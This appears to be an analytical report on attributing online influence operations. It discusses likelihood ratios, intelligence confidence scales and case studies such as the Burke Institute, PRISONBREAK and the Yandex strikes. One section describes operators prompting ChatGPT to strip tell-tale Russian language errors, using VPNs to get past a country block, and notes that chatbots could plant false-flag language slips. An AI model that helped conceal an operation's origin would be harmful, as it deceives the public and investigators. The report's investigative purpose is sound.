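Suppose the Russian state is suspected of running a network that posts about corruption in Ukraine. All the figures here are invented. The posts agree with the Kremlin's line, as they would in 90% of Russian operations on the subject. But so do 60% of the other accounts an analyst might examine, because many people are angry about corruption. The ratio for this contextual evidence is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. The network's channels also repost each other within minutes, which is four times as common in Russian state operations as elsewhere. Finally, someone traces the network's payments to a contractor of the Russian state, a finding 20 times as common when the state is responsible.

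| Evidence so far | Ratio | Analyst who starts at 20% | Sceptic who starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% | 2% |
| Contextual | 1.5 | 27% | 3% |
| Contextual and behavioural | 4 | 60% | 11% |
| All three | 20 | 97% | 71% |

In the third column, the full calculation is 0.25 × 1.5 × 4 × 20 = 30, or odds of 30 to 1. The sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 49 and ends at about 2.4 to 1.

The two people in the table agree about every piece of evidence. Without the payments, one thinks the Russian state is probably responsible and the other thinks it probably isn't. Outside researchers are usually in this position because they cannot see payments. Much of the disagreement about open-source attributions is therefore about priors, and additional weak evidence won't resolve it quickly. A second strong, independent technical finding, also with a ratio of 20, would bring the sceptic to 98%.

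The two analysts also cannot settle their priors by looking up how often Russia was to blame in the past. In Pamment and Smith's sample, 49% of reports attributed activity to actors in Russia and 12% to actors in Iran, but those shares depend partly on whom researchers chose to investigate. An analyst who used them as priors would be quicker to attribute an operation to Russia, which would add another Russian case to the record.

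Who benefits from a message is weak evidence of who posted it, for the same reason that the first ratio is small. Corruption ranks among Ukrainians' top concerns, so a message about it that helps the Kremlin may come from an honest citizen. If only 3% of other accounts took the Kremlin's line, the ratio would be 30 instead of 1.5. Pamment and Smith describe a group that an adversary created to inspire a demonstration and that Facebook removed in 2018. Hundreds of real people had signed up, and asking who benefited from their posts would have pointed to the adversary.

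Multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that each adds new information. The corruption case lists the same reposts twice, as simultaneous posting under technical evidence and as coordinated posting under behavioural evidence. If the behavioural item in the invented example only repeated something already counted, its ratio would be 1 instead of 4, and the first analyst would end at 88% and the sceptic at 38%. The contextual ratio would also fall to 1 if the analyst had picked the accounts because they agreed with the Kremlin.

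The likelihood ratios are mostly guesses. Pamment and Smith report that 67% of the cases attributed to China involved hacked or repurposed accounts, which gives the numerator of one ratio. The denominator would be how often everyone else uses such accounts, including people who are not running an operation.

### AI and language clues: the Burke Institute

Bad translation used to be one of the most useful clues for investigators. The operators in the International Burke Institute case told ChatGPT to hide such clues, wrote their prompts in Russian, and asked for social media comments mostly in English. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the campaign promoted the institute in several languages without the mistakes that had given earlier campaigns away.

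One mistake remained on the institute's website, where an article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called their government of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic original. Its own models had not generated the article, so the operators' precautions in ChatGPT did not apply to it. A Telegram channel linked to the same users, "American Observer", also used unidiomatic English, promising readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

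The slip indicates that the writer worked in a Slavic language, but it doesn't tie the writer to a government. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, so a real institute in Tel Aviv might publish the same clumsy sentence. Only OpenAI could see the better evidence. Besides asking for their origins to be hidden, the users connected through VPNs to get around the company's block on Russia. One of them also kept asking for Russian-language summaries of posts from a dozen Telegram channels, as someone reporting to a Russian-speaking manager might.

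AI also makes clean prose weaker evidence. When operators had to write English themselves, fluent text counted somewhat in an account's favour. Now a Russian operator's comments can be as fluent as a Canadian's, so the likelihood ratio for "no mistakes" is close to 1.

The institute has rejected the allegation. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the institute's statement that other people's use of its work is no proof of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". That is generally true, since anyone can promote a think tank without its knowledge. According to The Jerusalem Post, which reported the same statement, the institute chose Tel Aviv deliberately because Israel offered a natural setting for independent thought.

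The reply doesn't address the website itself, however. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whom the site listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute. Two other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. Brandt adds that UNICEF denied being a partner, that the institute names no founder or leader, and that nobody signed the rebuttal. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the byline on the migration article from a food scientist to one of the real authors. All this is good evidence that the institute deceives its readers, but it doesn't show who runs the institute.

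That question remains partly open because OpenAI could not establish the role of the institute's apparent representatives in Israel. They might be paid staff, sympathisers, or people who thought they had joined an ordinary think tank. OpenAI therefore attributed the ChatGPT accounts at the first of the four levels, actors based in a country. The sovereignty index's praise for Russia is compatible with almost any step on Healey's scale from "ignored" upwards, so the case cannot be placed on the scale with confidence.

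The operation's format doesn't help identify a sponsor. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, an American advertising firm runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy with Israeli money. The institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month, apparently to influence the answers that chatbots give about Israel.

### Weighing rival sponsors: the network aimed at Iranians

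Such operations also come from countries other than Russia, including Bulgaria, Israel and Ukraine in the case studies of Meta's August 2026 report. One of the most detailed public attributions to a sponsor friendly to the West comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) investigated a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which they called PRISONBREAK, that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

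Fittarelli and colleagues first established that the network was fake, and treated the sponsor as a separate question. Researchers at Clemson University had spotted the first 37 accounts. All the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's website, although most people use the phone app, and activity followed a working day in the Middle East. From this evidence, Fittarelli and colleagues concluded with high confidence that a professional team was running the accounts.

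The best clue to the sponsor was timing. On 23 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05 a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of the explosion at the gate, which several international news outlets mistook for real footage. The first apparently genuine video that Fittarelli and colleagues could find on X appeared a minute later. From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. The researchers inferred that the operators had known about the strike beforehand.

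They then used a method from intelligence work called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. This guards against the common mistake of collecting facts that fit a favourite suspect without asking whether they also fit the others.

| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
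|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent advance knowledge of Israeli strikes | Fits | Unclear | Against |
| Posts timed to match Israeli military action | Fits | Unclear | Against |
| Skilled use of AI video | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Fits | Unclear | Against |
| Activity began the day before Donald Trump's inauguration | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
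| Middle Eastern working hours | Fits | Unclear | Fits some |
| Similar campaigns already attributed to Israel | Fits | Against | Against |
| Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake video | Fits | Unclear | Against |

The rows on AI video and Persian fit every suspect equally well, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't help distinguish between suspects. The same problem can arise when a report presents sophisticated AI as a sign of a particular state.

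Israel ranks first because nothing in the table counts against it. Fittarelli and colleagues judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a contractor it closely supervised. They said they could not attribute the network conclusively because X does not give researchers the account data that might settle the matter.

The conclusion is plausible, but ten rows of "fits" make the case look stronger than it is. The first two rows both rest on the timing of the posts. The row on similar campaigns depends on other people's attributions to Israel. The foreign minister may have reposted the video because he was fooled, as journalists were. The link to the pro-Israel account partly reflects paid engagement. Of 83 accounts that had reshared one of its posts, 70 looked bought, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK content. That pattern would also appear if the pro-Israel account and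 PRISONBREAK had bought engagement from the same supplier.

Much therefore depends on the claim that the operators knew about the strike in advance. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first bomb. An AI tool can animate an old photograph of a gate much faster than that, and Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group might conceivably have made the video in time without advance notice. They think this is less likely, and the steady match between the network's posts and Israeli operations over several days supports their view. But the table has no column for an exiled Iranian opposition group with no government behind it. The timing is the main argument against such a group, so anyone who doubts that it shows advance knowledge should take this possibility seriously.

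The ratings for the suspects are also hard to combine. Fittarelli and colleagues gave Israel a "high" likelihood and the United States "medium-high". If only one of them ran the network, they can't both be more likely than not to have run it.

### False flags

A false flag is an operation designed to look like someone else's work. In 2016 a persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have hacked the Democratic National Committee and to be a Romanian with no strong political views. According to *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, the security firm CrowdStrike and others argued that the hackers were Russian, while Vladimir Putin denied that the Russian state was involved. The Mueller investigation later found that Russian military intelligence had created the persona.

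The Burke Institute's street address worked in a similar way. An analyst who took it at face value would have classified the institute as Israeli. Operators who use a false nationality can send investigators to the wrong country without framing anyone.

Pamment and Smith warn that the question of who benefits is especially open to false flags, because an operator can choose content that suits someone else. Language is now almost as easy to fake, since a user who can ask a chatbot to remove Russian mistakes can also ask it to add Persian ones. Suppose half of all Russian operations contain a Russian slip, against 1% of other activity, so that slips are 50 times as common in Russian operations. If other operators plant enough slips to raise the 1% to 5%, that ratio falls to 10, even though Russian operators haven't changed anything.

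Planting a hashtag or posting during another country's office hours is easy, but a trail of payments through a real contractor is harder to forge because it is expensive and leaves witnesses. A clue also deserves more trust if the operators tried to hide it. Someone who wanted to frame Russia for the Burke Institute would have had little reason to ask ChatGPT, in private, to remove signs of the Russian language. This test helps less with PRISONBREAK, because the account promoting friendship between Israelis and Iranians was public and anybody could have set it up.

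Nobody knows how common false flags are, because analysts record successful ones under the wrong sponsor. Published cases can show only the rate of failed false flags.

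## Standards of evidence and the wording of confidence

When analysts write "We assess with high confidence that Russia ran this network," they may mean that they think the claim is 95% likely to be true, or only that they trust their sources. Anyone who counts published attributions needs to know which they mean in order to estimate how many of those attributions are probably wrong.

### Likelihood and confidence

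Likelihood is how probable a conclusion is, given the evidence, and confidence is how good that evidence is. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who has never seen the coin, and has heard a rumour that it is weighted but not which way, might also say 50%, but with low confidence. Both would accept the same odds on the next toss. After ten heads in a row, though, the second person should change their estimate a great deal and the first hardly at all.

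*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the directive. It attaches percentages to seven terms for likelihood but none to confidence, which depends on the analyst's reasoning, sources and grasp of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

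The sentence "We have high confidence that Russia probably ran the network" would break the rule against stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. One reader might remember "high" and think the matter almost settled, while another might remember "probably", which means a likelihood of 55–80%. An analyst who followed the rule might write: "Russia probably ran the network. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because we have seen login records but no payments."

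Senior officials had complained that sentences of the first kind were confusing, according to a National Intelligence University (2024) paper written in 2019 and made public five years later. The new rule didn't end the confusion, partly because agencies disagreed about what the levels meant. All of them looked mainly at source quality, but some also considered how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

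Likelihood and confidence are still connected, because weak evidence cannot support near certainty. The university's example of nonsense is a forecast, made with low confidence, that one invented country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. A published attribution that pairs "almost certainly" with low confidence therefore contains a mistake.

In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that the officials' probability estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and that the president found the discussion confusing, even misleading. An estimate of 40% alone doesn't show whether an official thought the evidence pointed elsewhere or marked down a strong case because it was circumstantial.

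### One phrase on several scales

British analysts also state likelihood and confidence separately. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a "probability yardstick" with seven ranges, similar to the American ones.

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
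| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British ranges have gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 50% has no term to use. British analysts then rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is.

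Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) also has three grades of confidence, none with a percentage attached. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that its sources are doubtful.

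Microsoft took its definitions of confidence from a 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises the estimate for attaching confidence to the claim that Iranian military entities "were working" on weapons without giving a likelihood. The agencies had no reason to write "we assess" if they were certain, and should have given a likelihood if they weren't. Microsoft also tells its analysts to use words such as "probably", which avoids the problem if they do so.

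STIX, a data format that security teams use to exchange threat reports, expresses confidence as a single number. A 2017 proposal at OASIS, the standards body behind the format, defined it as the producer's confidence, from 0 to 100, that its data are correct. Anyone using another scale would have to convert it with a fixed table. One participant on an OASIS (2016) mailing list had already warned that a report marked "high" in one program might appear in another as the top grade of the Admiralty scale, which means that other sources have confirmed it, even though none had.

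The NATO study by Smith and colleagues includes a conversion table that divides 0 to 100 into five steps and lists the equivalent terms on several scales. The Microsoft column has five grades, from "very low" to "very high", with "high" at 60–79. But Microsoft's paper has only three grades and no numbers, and Smith and colleagues call it a three-tier model in the text beside the table. Their own verdict on the corruption campaign was "high confidence", meaning at least 80%, which is "very high" in the table.

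The words "high confidence" in that verdict could therefore mean any of the following.

| Scale | What "high confidence" means |
|---|---|
| American directive | Good evidence and reasoning, with no percentage |
| British rating | A sound and stable basis, with no percentage |
| Microsoft's paper | High-quality information or a question that allows a solid judgement, with no percentage |
| NATO table, Microsoft column | 60–79 |
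| NATO table, STIX column | 80–100 |
| STIX as one security product displays it | 70–100 |
| NATO study's worked example | At least 80% |

The figures for EclecticIQ's security product come from its *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*. A STIX confidence value of 75 would be "high" on that scale and "medium" in the NATO table.

Suppose a database contains 100 "high confidence" attributions by analysts who judge their own accuracy correctly. If the analysts used the table's Microsoft column, between 21 and 40 are wrong. If they used the definition in the worked example, at most 20 are wrong. If they followed Microsoft's actual paper, nobody can work out how many are wrong.

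Words for likelihood are easier to translate. OpenAI described the people behind the International Burke Institute's ChatGPT accounts as "very likely" in Russia, which means at least 80% on the American scale and in the NATO table, as does the nearest British term. But a scale only helps if analysts use it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the directive's scale. The analyst proposes replacing its seven bands with four.

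### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check an attribution only as far as its publisher discloses the evidence. Microsoft bases most of its attributions on public data alone and does not use classified information, so another analyst could in principle repeat much of the work. In OpenAI's case against the Burke Institute, anyone can confirm that the institute copied articles and misused experts' names, but outsiders cannot confirm that the ChatGPT users were in Russia.

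| Publisher | What it usually discloses | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Case studies with descriptions of prompts and examples of posts | The posts and websites, but not the chats or account records |
| Meta | Numbers of accounts, advertising spending, examples and probable origin | Linked websites; approved researchers can see data from removed networks |
| Google | Short notices giving the number of YouTube channels closed, the country and the topics | Very little |
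| TikTok | Numbers of accounts and followers, country of operation and target audience | Very little |
| X | Occasional totals, since it stopped the regular data releases of the Twitter years | Posts from accounts that are still online |
| Analysis firms and academics | Methods and examples, and sometimes lists of accounts | Public posts and domains, but not who logged in or paid |

A takedown can destroy evidence because it removes the posts that an outsider would need to examine. Smith and colleagues recommend secure facilities where vetted researchers could query the platforms' technical data without taking copies away.

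Many investigators have no published method to compare their work with. Smith and Bateman surveyed 97 people who work on influence operations and found that 38% had written guidance (*Best Practice Guidance For Influence Operations Research*, 2022). At technology companies 57% had it, but only one respondent there said it was public. Attribution was one of the three areas where the fewest people had guidance and the most felt an acute need for it. Three-quarters of respondents had colleagues review their work, but review was least common in government, where outsiders are also least likely to see the evidence.

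### Inherited attribution

An inherited attribution is one that an organisation takes from someone else without doing its own investigation. If a platform announces that a network is Russian, a think tank repeats this in a report, and a newspaper cites both, the reader has three sources that all rely on one investigation.

The odds from the previous section show how misleading it can be to count the same finding twice. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 20% and treats the platform's finding as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability rises to 83%. If the analyst then mistakes the think tank's report for a second investigation of equal weight, it rises to 99%. The report should have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the think tank would have repeated the finding whether or not it was true.

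Some researchers do not adopt a government's attribution when they have not seen the evidence for it. In October 2020 American voters received threatening emails purportedly from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and a video appeared that supposedly showed someone hacking voter registration systems. The US government blamed Iran. Researchers at the Election Integrity Partnership (2020) analysed the announcement and concluded that the Proud Boys had not sent the emails and that the video did not show such a hack, but said they could not "provide independent attribution" to Iran. The Independent Media Institute's *Why the latest cyber attacks were disinformation not voting system breaches* (2020) reported this as contradicting the federal agencies. However, the researchers had not found evidence against Iranian involvement and had only declined to vouch for evidence they had not seen.

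The wording of an attribution can also become stronger as others repeat it. The Authoritarian Interference Tracker, a database of Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity, takes its cases from journalists, security experts and governments. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Authoritarian Interference Tracker FAQ*, it includes only incidents with a credible public attribution. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue now publishes the tracker, and ISD's *Methodology* counts actors as "state-sponsored" if they act in "material alignment" with one of the three governments. An analyst could therefore describe a network as "aligned with Russia", to avoid claiming that Russia ran it, and the tracker could still list it as state-sponsored.

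Two announcements can support each other if they rest on separate data. Meta's finding about the Burke Institute came from Meta's own records, so it adds evidence to OpenAI's finding, although less than it would have if Meta had found the accounts without a tip.

### How much evidence each use requires

Evidence strong enough for a platform to ban an account may be much too weak for a prosecutor, who has to connect a particular person to a particular crime.

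| Use | What someone has to show | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | It broke the platform's rules, for example by hiding who runs it | The platform, then anyone who hears an appeal |
| Publishing a name | The named person or organisation took part | Readers, and a court if the person sues for libel |
| Imposing sanctions | The target meets the legal grounds for sanctions | The government, then a court if the target challenges it |
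| Convicting someone | The defendant committed a specific offence | A criminal court, beyond reasonable doubt |

American authorities used several of these measures against Russian operations before the 2024 election. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Interference Interrupted*, they acted against web domains connected to Doppelganger and sanctioned ten individuals and two entities. They also charged two employees of Russian state media with channelling almost $10 million to an online content company in Tennessee. The charges depended on evidence of payments, which analysts working from public posts rarely have.

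Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform must give users its reasons for removing their content or suspending them. Users can challenge the decision by complaining to the platform, going to an independent dispute body or suing. The stated reason determines what the platform has to prove. A platform that bans an account for using a false identity needs evidence of the false identity, but it would have to support a much harder claim if it told the user that they worked for Russian intelligence. The European Commission can also fine a platform for failing to reduce risks to elections, but such a case is mainly about the platform's precautions.

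Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge such decisions in court. In their experience, a robust attribution needs independent evidence from at least two of three categories (technical, behavioural and contextual) and a statement of what evidence is missing. A platform that only wants to enforce its rules can often do without contextual evidence.

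ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises a paper by Jeremy Davis, who thinks international law is inconsistent about how much evidence a state needs before responding to a cyberattack. A state that takes countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful steps short of force, must in effect be right beyond reasonable doubt about who wronged it, while a state that uses force in self-defence needs only a reasonable belief. Davis would require more evidence for more severe responses, with a preponderance of the evidence for countermeasures and "clear and convincing" evidence for force.

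Lawyers often describe a preponderance of the evidence as anything over 50% and proof beyond reasonable doubt as over 90%, although courts usually avoid numbers. A "high confidence" attribution at 60–79% would meet the first standard but not the second. Counts of operations also depend on the standard used. In the same set of operations, the number that led to bans would probably be the largest, the number with a published sponsor smaller, and the number that led to convictions by far the smallest.

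### Scoring attributions

DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group, has tried to grade attributions in public. Its *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) introduced the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, a database of allegations about that year's US election. Researchers checked each allegation against 18 statements and gave it a point for each one that was true.

| Category | Points | Examples of statements that earn a point |
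|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 5 | The source has no financial interest in the result and no link to a political campaign |
| Objectivity, or lack of bias | 3 | The wording is unemotional and the headline matches the content |
| Evidence | 5 | The attribution names those responsible and uses information only its source could obtain |
| Transparency | 5 | The data are open, the limitations are stated and a third party has corroborated the finding |

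DFRLab considered allegations scoring 15 or more especially reliable and advised careful scrutiny of those scoring six or below. It measured impact separately by adding up Facebook, Twitter and Reddit reactions to articles about each allegation over the following seven days.

Two of the allegations with the most impact were among the least transparent. One was the news that officials had told Bernie Sanders's campaign about Russian attempts to interfere. In the other, unnamed officials alleged that "foreign adversaries" had infiltrated the George Floyd protests. Technology companies made the most transparent allegations. When DFRLab (2024) relaunched the tracker for the next presidential election, it again found platforms more evidence-driven than American agencies. It could no longer measure impact in the same way, because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, and other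 platforms had restricted their data. The new edition used the Breakout Scale, so it rated how far the operation had spread instead of how far the accusation had.

The score is a good test of how well someone presents an attribution, but it can't show whether the attribution is true. An independent think tank could describe an operation calmly, discuss its reach, name a state and explain the state's motive. That would earn 12 of the 18 points without any shared data, explained method, private information or corroboration. A more cautious think tank that declined to name a sponsor would lose a point. The point for corroboration is easy to award by mistake if the third party did not reach its conclusion independently.

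The tracker counts allegations rather than operations. To be included, an allegation had to be new, relate to the election and mainly concern digital interference, but a president's claim counted as new whatever the evidence. DFRLab's *Evaluating contradictory foreign interference allegations in the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) reported 80 allegations shortly before the vote, and DFRLab's *A look back at 2024* (2025) reported more than 75 for the 2024 election. The similar totals don't show that the amount of foreign interference stayed about the same.

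### A checklist for published attributions

The questions below apply to an attribution from any source. The last column answers them for OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute.

| Question | Warning sign | The Burke Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it blame? | "Russian" could mean a place, a company or the government | People in Russia; no sponsor named |
| How likely is the claim? | A confidence level with no likelihood | "Very likely", or 80–95% on the American scale |
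| What kinds of evidence support it? | Only content and motive | Prompts, connections and language slips |
| What can an outsider check? | No examples, accounts or domains | The copied articles and false experts, but not the chats |
| Has anyone confirmed it with their own data? | Every source leads back to one announcement | Meta, after a tip from OpenAI |
| What else could explain the evidence? | No alternative considered | A real institute with Russian-speaking staff, though this wouldn't explain the requests to hide Russian clues |
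| What does the publisher leave open? | No gaps admitted | The role of the apparent representatives in Israel |
| What might the publisher gain? | An undisclosed client or political interest | OpenAI has an interest in appearing vigilant |
| How has the accused replied? | Nobody asked, or the reply avoids the evidence | It denied the allegation, but the denial did not explain the false experts |
| What is the attribution for? | A weak finding used to justify a severe penalty | Strong enough for a ban, too weak to sanction a sponsor |

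## Checking attributions against outages, leaks and court records

An attribution can be wrong even when it is carefully worded and well supported. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing attributions with evidence that the analysts didn't have when they made them. Such evidence is scarce, and it tends to appear when operators lose their internet connection, someone leaks a contractor's files, or prosecutors have to justify their claims to a judge.

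### The Yandex strikes

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the company often called Russia's Google, in Sasovo on 8 October, the Kaluga region on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October (Allnutt, 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Within a day of the last strike, people on X were claiming that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent in communities that supported Germany's AfD, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK. They were attributing accounts to Russia en masse, on the reasoning that an account must be Russian if it stops posting when a Russian data centre stops working.

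Six of the most shared posts about the strikes on Yandex drew 6.3 million views, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a chart showing activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then 56%, and the newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim. President Zelenskyy told a conference in Warsaw that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on social media. Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections, as Vivdych reported in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* (2026).

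The most frequently cited chart was genuine but did not measure social media accounts. It came from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, and showed automated requests from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of their recent peak. Most of those requests came from Yandex's web crawlers, programs that fetch pages for a search engine to index. Crawlers and fake accounts that post automatically are both called bots, but they do different things. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis for the German research institute CeMAS, adds that the chart covered only "verified" bots, whose operators Cloudflare has identified. One popular version placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which contained no data about the party.

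Graphika then counted posts in the communities that the claims described. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the claims had lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. Zdechovský's chart gave no platform or source, so nobody could repeat its count.

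LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, looked instead at networks that analysts had already linked to Russia. The networks kept the same weekly pattern of activity after the strikes, according to Vivdych's *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (2026). This is a better test of whether the strikes silenced Russian operators, because it doesn't depend on guessing which AfD supporters are Russian.

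Two Ukrainian studies did find declines. The research team CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messaging on three of the five topics it tracked fell on both 8 and 11 October (Vivdych, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, 2026). This is weak evidence because, if each topic were as likely to rise as to fall on any day, the same three or more topics would fall on both days about 10% of the time, and more often if the topics moved together. Propagandists may also have dropped their usual topics to talk about the strikes.

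Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, reported a sharp drop in suspicious accounts' activity on Facebook and Telegram, according to the Ukrainian news site Texty's *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* ("What the strikes on Russian Yandex's data centres affected"). The centre has an interest in the strikes looking effective, but its finding may be consistent with Graphika's. Graphika also saw declines, most clearly in Russian-speaking spaces, where more people presumably depend on Russian services.

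### What the Yandex test could detect

Graphika's result refutes the viral claims, but it doesn't show that few AfD accounts are Russian. The expected fall in posts during an outage is the share of posts that come from Russian-run accounts, multiplied by the share of those posts that depend on the damaged infrastructure. The shares below are invented.

| Posts from Russian-run accounts | Share of those that need Yandex | Expected fall in posts | Outside the 38% range? |
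|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 60% | Yes |
| 20% | All | 20% | No |
| 20% | A quarter | 5% | No |
| 60% | A tenth | 6% | No |

In the last row, most of the community's posts are Russian, yet the outage would have almost no visible effect. Actual dependence on Yandex is probably low, because Russia has blocked X since 2022 and anyone posting on it from Russia already needs a VPN or a server abroad. A fire in Vladimir would not affect an operator using a rented server in another country.

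The number of accounts fell by only 15, or 1.4%, so it is unlikely that hundreds of regular posters vanished. This count is a more sensitive measure than the number of posts, but it can't detect Russian accounts that never relied on Yandex. Continued posting is therefore almost no evidence of an account's origin, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Researchers could have settled more with access to platform data. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) notes that much of the apparent corroboration came from anecdotes about how social media felt. Experts quoted in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026) said that people had started to "see what they wanted to see". DiResta adds that shrinking access to data made the claim harder to check. EU law gives researchers a right to request data from large platforms,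 but Holnburger says the procedures are slow and platforms often refuse.

### The Scottish accounts and Iran's shutdowns

Iran's shutdowns are a better test because a national blackout affects far more operators than the loss of one company's data centres, and because the main attribution came before the shutdowns. In September 2024, *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described more than 80 X accounts that posed as British people, mostly women, and supported Scottish independence. The accounts had published about 250,000 posts since late 2021. Linvill and Warren, of Clemson University, judged that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) or someone acting for it ran the accounts.

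To be included, an account had to post about Scottish independence, have been created in 2021 or later, have no identifiable real owner and share images original to the campaign. It also had to belong to a group of at least four accounts whose timing and software were too similar to be a coincidence. These criteria would exclude most real activists, but they show only that the accounts acted together.

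The link to Iran rested mainly on an apparently invented story about American whistleblowers at Souda Bay, a naval base in Crete. The story was published in November 2023 on notourwar.com, which shared an IP address with three sites that Microsoft had attributed to Iran. The only accounts that spread it on X were a group that commented in Persian and the supposed Scots, who used hashtags that nobody else used. IUVM Press, part of an organisation whose domains the United States had seized as IRGC fronts, then republished the article word for word. The supposed Scots also attacked Israeli athletes with the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood" just after it had appeared on a related IUVM site. The attribution depends partly on Microsoft's, but the hashtags and the phrase are Clemson's own evidence.

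Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. UK Defence Journal's *Dozens of pro indy accounts go dark after Israeli strikes* reports that dozens of the accounts Clemson had identified stopped posting on 12 June, and quotes a pseudonymous researcher who thought the strikes had cut them off from their control systems. The dates don't quite fit that explanation. Network disruptions began on 13 June, but the complete national shutdown lasted only from 18 to 25 June. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation analysis, says in *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran’s Influence Operation* that the fake accounts it followed returned 16 days after 13 June, or about 29 June. The silence therefore seems to have begun before the full shutdown and outlasted it. Operators in Iran might have stopped because they had fled their offices or been given other work. Either reason would still link the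 accounts to Iran, but the outage would not have caused the silence.

The January 2026 shutdown gave a clearer result. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) dates it to 8–18 January, and this time the Iranian authorities cut the connection, during domestic unrest. UK Defence Journal had been watching accounts such as "fiona" and "jake", a self-described "Scottish lad". In the days before the shutdown, they made increasingly wild false claims, including that crowds had trapped a London-appointed governor general in his residence. Jake's last post announced that on 8 January the United Kingdom had "ceased to exist in the hearts of Scots". The accounts stopped posting within hours of the shutdown.

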